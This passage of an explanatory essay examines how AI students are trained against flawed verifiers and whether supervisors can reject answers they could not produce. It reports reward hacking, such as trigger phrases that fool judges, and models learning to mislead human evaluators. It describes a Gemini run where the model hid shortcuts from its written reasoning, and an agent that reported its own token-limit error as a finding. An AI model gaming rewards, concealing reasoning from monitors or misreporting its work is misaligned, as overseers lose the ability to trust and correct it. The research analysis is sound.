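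Passing wrong answers was more dangerous than rejecting right ones. In one test in *Checking the Checkers*, the verifier passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the student began its answers with it but still did most of the arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the student learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy with clean training was 85.6%.

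Two properties of the trigger explained most of these outcomes. One was how often the student used it before training. The other, which Egashira and colleagues call conditional advantage, was how much better or worse than average the answers containing it truly were. Common triggers that went with bad answers led to collapse, while triggers that went with good answers led to a plateau. Rare triggers that went with bad answers tended to disappear. In the simple model above, an error's share can shrink but never reaches zero, whereas a real student may lose a rare error before training can amplify it. Training can't reinforce an error the student never samples, just as it can't reinforce a right answer with zero probability.

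The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how well the students would perform after it. In another test, the verifier passed answers that were close to the correct number, and both students stalled once nearly all their answers passed. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the students ended up worse, especially OLMo. The students probably learned from these one-sided mistakes to aim too high or too low.

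A language model acting as a verifier can make such errors without anyone planting them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases, with no answer, passed 80.6% of the time with Llama-3-70B, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with the reasoning model o1. In one training run with a vulnerable verifier, 94% of the student's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". With another verifier, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the student learned to submit empty answers.

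Training doesn't find every gap, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied mistakes already in a published set of programming tests, rather than planted ones. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, pass 15.3% of the programs that a fuller set rejects, though only about half of those programs are actually wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training on leaky MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. Passing a weak test by accident gives the student no trick to reuse on other problems, whereas an opening phrase works on all of them.

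### Misled people and silent shortcuts

People can also be persuaded by wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators judged computer programs and answers to questions. Training with an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade these evaluators even when the answers were wrong. To check that the reward was responsible, the researchers trained again with a reward for actual correctness. More answers were then right, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell.

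The reason is clearest for the question-answering task. This second reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so the model did not improve its explanations. They were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Finding the right answer and explaining it convincingly are partly separate skills, so a supervisor may well accept a well-presented wrong answer more often than a badly explained right one, as in the worked example.

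In later experiments with language models as judges, the outcome again depended on the supervisor's ability. In *Checking the Checkers*, students learned to write medical answers, which a judge scored against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, a trend that did not appear with a strong judge.

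Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty in effect rejected answers whose reasoning revealed a shortcut but missed shortcuts left out of the reasoning.

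Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

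In a comparable run where the reward did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other run. The experiment was small and did not feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But anyone who judged progress by reading the penalized model's reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rare. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

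### Letting the supervisor abstain

A supervisor who may say "I don't know" can avoid many random mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is confident on 60% of four-option questions, and excludes the right answer on 2% of those and 30% of the rest. If it must always name an option, it makes mistakes on 13.2% of the questions, and less than half of the error-free gap remains. If it abstains when unsure, there are 40% fewer labels, but 92% of the gap remains. Abstaining also removes the most harmful labels, whose 30% error rate is above the 25% limit and so steers the student away from the right answer.

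However, abstention leaves the student with labels only on the easier questions. It also does nothing about persuasive errors, because a supervisor who finds an error convincing is not unsure about it. It may even make the problem worse, since the evaluators who were unsure about correct but badly explained answers would have abstained on those answers while still approving polished mistakes.

### Adding supervisors with different blind spots

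Developers can require each answer to pass two supervisors. The benefit depends on whether they fall for the same errors. The table extends the worked example, assuming that the two supervisors judge each kind of answer independently:

| Answer | Passes one supervisor | Passes two with different blind spots | Passes two with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| Clumsy error | 10% | 1% | 1% |
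| Persuasive error | 90% | 9% | 81% |

If the second supervisor rejects the persuasive error as often as clumsy ones, right answers now pass far more often than every kind of error, and training leads the model to the right answer. If both supervisors have the same blind spot, adding the second does harm because the persuasive error's advantage over the right answer grows from a ratio of 1.13 to 1.27. The error then catches up with the right answer after 11 rounds instead of 22.

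Language models tend to fall into the second case. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In one study, more sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Another study found larger benefits and stopped two stock phrases from fooling the judges. Neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning, where training would push the student toward whatever errors the panel still missed.

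### Refreshing the verifier

Developers can keep updating the supervisor as the student changes, rather than correcting it only once. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers searched for meaningless strings that a judge would accept, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 655 to 42, and the students no longer collapsed. But a new search found more strings that the improved judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

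A verifier that accepts meaningless strings is easy to repair because anyone can see that the strings are wrong. Somebody has to recognize a persuasive error before a verifier can be trained to reject it. Stronger judges don't always solve this. When student models trained against judges that reason at length, they learned to write answers that also fooled the separate, more trusted judge meant to measure their progress.

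Correcting for known error rates does not help with persuasive errors either. Researchers can estimate how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake and adjust the rewards to match, as the corrected recovery formula does for exclusions. This works when mistakes are random, but it treats every passing answer the same way, so the persuasive error stays ahead of the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one such correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the student's.

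Egashira and colleagues tried a stronger remedy, alternating between the flawed verifier and the perfect one. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was enough to keep students improving when they would otherwise have levelled off. Students heading for collapse needed it every second step. In most cases the students still learned the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier ended up passing everything. All further progress came from the steps with the perfect verifier, which a supervisor who cannot recognize its own persuasive errors does not have.

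## Whether supervisors can reject what they could not produce

Most of the methods above need a supervisor who is better at rejecting answers than at giving them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, makes the most general argument that supervisors have this advantage. Cheng wrote it to explain why negative-only training works as well as it does.

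Cheng compares two questions that developers can put to a supervisor, "Which response is better?" and "What is wrong with this response?" The first has no complete answer, because what counts as better depends on the reader and on many qualities that affect one another. The right amount of detail, for example, depends on how much the reader already knows. Cheng argues that the second question is easier in a way that does not depend on the amount of data, for three reasons:

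1. One counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirmations proves it. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry.
2. Errors are finite in kind, and a supervisor can check for each one separately without knowing what the best answer would be.
3. Prohibitions accumulate. Each new one removes some possible answers and never lets any back in, so in the end almost everything left is acceptable.

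If all three hold, a supervisor who cannot write a good answer can still train a student to write one. Cheng compares this to chess, where a grandmaster's skill lies largely in knowing which moves to avoid.

### One flaw is enough, if someone finds it

Popper's asymmetry between refuting and proving applies to claims about an unlimited number of cases, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. A written proof has a limited number of steps, so a reader can confirm it by checking every one. One invalid step still invalidates the proof, but the supervisor has to find that step without objecting to sound ones.

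This gets harder with length. Suppose a supervisor overlooks 10% of invalid steps and wrongly objects to 1% of valid ones, and rejects a proof after any objection:

| Steps in the proof | Sound proofs passed | Proofs with one invalid step passed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 61% | 6% | 0.54 |
| 200 | 13% | 1% | 0.12 |

The supervisor judges single steps equally well in every row. On long proofs it rejects nearly everything, including right answers, so its rejections are no longer useful.

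Some wrong answers are hard to reject without finding a better answer. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to the start. If a student proposes such a route, the supervisor can reject it by finding one node it misses. But if the student wrongly answers that the network has no such route, the supervisor usually has to find one to show the mistake. Similarly, to reject a proposed shortest path as too long, the supervisor normally has to find a shorter one.

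A counterexample can also be false. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A supervisor would have to know how such experiments go wrong to reject that finding.

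### Errors that nobody can list

Cheng's examples of errors include contradictions, wrong formats, false statements and prohibited content such as malware. A supervisor can see a contradiction or a wrong format in the answer itself, but needs outside knowledge to recognize a false statement. For example, the supervisor has to know something about Paris or Germany to reject "Paris is the capital of Germany". The rule "state no falsehoods" is short and covers every false statement, but a supervisor needs to know the relevant facts to apply it, and the rule doesn't supply them. Cheng's list is finite because it names kinds of error, and the difficulty is in recognizing the instances.

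Open-ended work can also be wrong because of what it omits. A report on a drug may contain only true sentences but leave out the trial in which patients died. Only a reader who knows about the trial, or knows to look for one, will notice. The second premise requires the supervisor to check for errors without considering the report's purpose, which is impossible here because that purpose determines whether the omission is an error.

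### What is left after the prohibitions

Each prohibition shrinks the set of permitted answers, but the set can keep shrinking without most of the answers left in it ever being right. If a model could write 10¹⁰⁰ different texts, prohibiting 99.99% of them would leave 10⁹⁶. The cardiologist's rejections are all correct, but no matter how many there are, three diagnoses remain open.

Cheng's examples of prohibitions are rules against generating malware, fabricating citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts. The reply "I can't help with that" obeys all four. Developers could prohibit unhelpful replies too, but then the supervisor has to decide what would have been helpful. Prohibitions of this kind can also conflict, although Cheng says they do not. For example, it may be impossible to include every relevant risk in a summary and keep it under 100 words.

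Cheng expects that a language model that avoids what is clearly wrong will mostly write something reasonable because of its pretraining. The results on negative-only training fit this, but the main ones used an answer key, so they did not test how well a supervisor without one can reject wrong answers.

The paper concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone "may resist negative specification", and leaves them to training on preferences. Prohibitions would cover safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. On hard questions, however, factual accuracy is also difficult to specify through prohibitions, because a diagnosis can be consistent with every test result and established fact and still name the wrong disease. The argument works best when an answer breaks a known rule, and is weakest on the questions where a supervisor most needs help.

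### Recognizing facts and recalling them

Measurements on language models support a narrower version of the claim. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. After each pass through the training sentences, they asked the models to state each fact, confirm it and reject a false version. In every model family, the ability to verify came first, so for a while the models could reliably judge facts they could not yet state.

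One likely reason is that verifying a fact takes a single yes-or-no decision, whereas stating it requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the old facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and stabilized at a much higher level.

They found the same order in commercial models by asking about events with different amounts of web coverage. When there was little coverage, models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more coverage they could verify the facts but not state them, and with a great deal they could do both. So a supervisor who can reject wrong answers but not produce right ones knows a moderate amount about the subject, and one who knows too little can do neither.

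The advantage of checking an answer over producing one is easy to overstate. GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. These percentages are not comparable, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores.

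Youden's J, the share of right scores accepted minus the share of wrong scores accepted, gives a fairer comparison. Suppose a model could recall half of the scores with certainty and had no information about the rest. It would accept every right score and no wrong ones in the first half, and accept right and wrong scores equally often in the second, so its J would be 0.50. GPT 5.4's J was 0.80 − 0.12, or 0.68. The difference of 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.10, is what the model could recognize beyond what it could recall.

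Recognition at this level is useful for choosing between two candidate scores, but much less so for finding the right score among many by elimination. If one of two scores is right, GPT 5.4 accepts only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time, assuming its two verdicts are independent. Given 100 scores, one of them right, it would accept about 12 wrong ones.

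Plausible errors were harder to reject. *The Future of Facts* also tested models on whether a song had held a certain rank on a music chart in a certain week. Models rejected a random song from the top ten more often than a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later. Similarly, when the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the open models learned to state the new one but accepted both as correct. Cheng describes errors as stable, but a supervisor may keep accepting answers that used to be right after the facts change.

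Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, preserved the ability to accept true statements better than the ability to reject false ones. More reasoning did not improve verification overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

### Mathematics, code and people

The gap can be much larger for problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a model with a billion parameters that learned to tell correct Hamiltonian cycles from incorrect ones. It scored each answer from its own probabilities, using the same formula as DPO. The model judged cycles accurately, including on new networks, but never generated a correct one.

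This is possible because the formula scores an answer by comparing its probability before and after training. If training raises a right answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion and leaves the wrong answers' probabilities unchanged, the score clearly separates them, but the model will still almost never write the right answer. A supervisor can therefore reject wrong answers well without being able to produce right ones. The result doesn't show that this ability is common, because researchers had trained this model for the purpose on a task where every mistake is easy to define.

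Results are much worse where mistakes are subtle. When Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a verifier, for example, it missed most of its own errors in olympiad mathematics. Weak supervisors also do badly at ranking wrong answers. When Yao and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 compare pairs of wrong answers directly, the models' choices matched the measure of wrongness 49.6% and 49.4% of the time, no better than chance.

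People do not always find it easier to reject a wrong answer than to give the right one. In a study by Wang, Mai and colleagues, workers who ruled out classes for photographs beat random picking by a smaller margin than other workers who named the class. However, the photographs were easy, so the study did not test questions beyond the workers' knowledge.

### Judges of their own work

Developers often use a language model to judge answers from the same model or a closely related one. *Self-attribution bias* reports how this affects checks of computer code, using AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen faulty one. AUROC was 0.99 when models judged a fixed set of programs from elsewhere and 0.89 when they judged programs they had just written. The models therefore misordered 11% of pairs instead of 1%, and a test on other models'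 code would not have revealed the increase.

Greater ability does not seem to reduce models' bias toward their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more advanced models were no less biased than the others, and sometimes more so.

When a strong model prefers its own answers, those answers may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies based on subjective tasks cannot separate this justified preference from bias. Studies that use questions with known answers can, because researchers can look at the cases in which the judge was wrong. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judgement suffers more on the questions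 they got wrong. On those questions, a supervisor would have to reject wrong answers without being able to produce right ones.

Self-preference may not explain all of that drop, because a question that a model gets wrong is also harder for it to judge. Researchers can test this by showing the judge another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge accepts that answer just as readily, the cause is ignorance. Feng also found that rewording answers so that judges could not recognize their own made judgements more accurate, though not every kind of rewording helped.

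Self-preference would do the most harm on work that has no answer key and that people still do better than models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If such a model ranked its own output above better human work, a student trained on the rankings would move away from the better answer, and a developer without expert graders would have no way to notice.

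### Help from critiques

A supervisor who cannot find a flaw may still recognize it when someone points it out. In the 200-step proof, most of the supervisor's trouble comes from having 200 chances to raise a false objection. Suppose a model first reads each proof and names the most doubtful step, and the supervisor checks only that step. If the model names the invalid step in 80% of flawed proofs, the supervisor rejects 72% of flawed proofs and 1% of sound ones. Without any improvement in the supervisor's mathematics, J rises from 0.12 to 0.71.

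The gain shrinks if wrong critiques are persuasive. If the supervisor accepts 30% of them instead of 1%, it rejects 78% of flawed proofs but also 30% of sound ones, and J falls to 0.48. A critic from the same family as the student may also miss the student's mistakes, and then the supervisor never looks at the faulty step.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did an AI judge. This is evidence that the reviews were useful, but it doesn't show that they raised the rate of error detection. A study measuring that would need to give readers papers with known errors, show the critique to only some of them, and count the sound passages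 that each group wrongly rejected.

Access to the underlying work may matter as much as the critique. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one automated reviewer of AI-written papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviewers who also examined the artifacts behind the papers uncovered three kinds of failure.

### Which wrong answers leave a trace

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between producing and verifying. For training on rejections, it is more useful to sort tasks by what a wrong answer leaves behind for someone to find:

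| Task | Trace of a wrong answer | What can find it | What still takes competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A step that does not follow | A proof checker | Deciding whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Proposed Hamiltonian cycle | A missing or repeated node | A short program | Nothing |
| Computer program | A failed test, if a test covers the fault | The tests | Choosing the tests |
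| New training method | Little or no measured gain | Running the method | Making the comparison fair |
| Well-documented fact | A conflict with a record | A search | Knowing which record is current |
| Claim that no Hamiltonian cycle exists | None, until someone finds a cycle | A search, which may take too long | Finding the cycle |
| Research report | Sometimes a contradiction | A careful reader | Noticing omissions and weak inferences |
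| Diagnosis with no decisive test | The later course of the illness | Time | Judging the case before then |
| Graphic design | None | Nothing mechanical | Taste |

In the first two rows, every wrong answer leaves a trace that a machine can find, so the supervisor doesn't need to be able to solve the problem or even follow the solution. OpenAI's proof of a result in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, is an extreme case. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written version runs to 1,147 pages and had not been released when physicists appointed by the company affirmed the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean checks every step as accurately in a long proof as in a short one, whereas a human reader becomes less accurate as the proof gets longer. An expert must still judge whether the formal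 statement captures the question physicists meant to ask, because Lean cannot.

Tests and measurements let supervisors reject some work they could not have produced. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain. Someone who could not have invented either technique can compare those numbers without relying on the agents' own accounts, which Owen and Bye warn may be more favourable. The experiment must still be sound, because setup errors such as GPT-6 Astra's token limit can also produce convincing numbers.

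Lower in the table, the supervisor's own knowledge matters more. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. When they asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information, while a human designer produced a clean chart. No test catches a cluttered graphic, so someone has to look at it and object.

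Developers can make errors in some tasks easier to detect by changing what they ask the student to submit. They can ask for a formal proof instead of a written one, the code and data behind a result, or a source for each factual claim. The supervisor can then reject an answer because the code does not run or a source does not support the claim. This works for mistakes in what the student wrote, but it can miss omissions. For example, a drug report can have a sound source for every sentence and still leave out the trial in which patients died.
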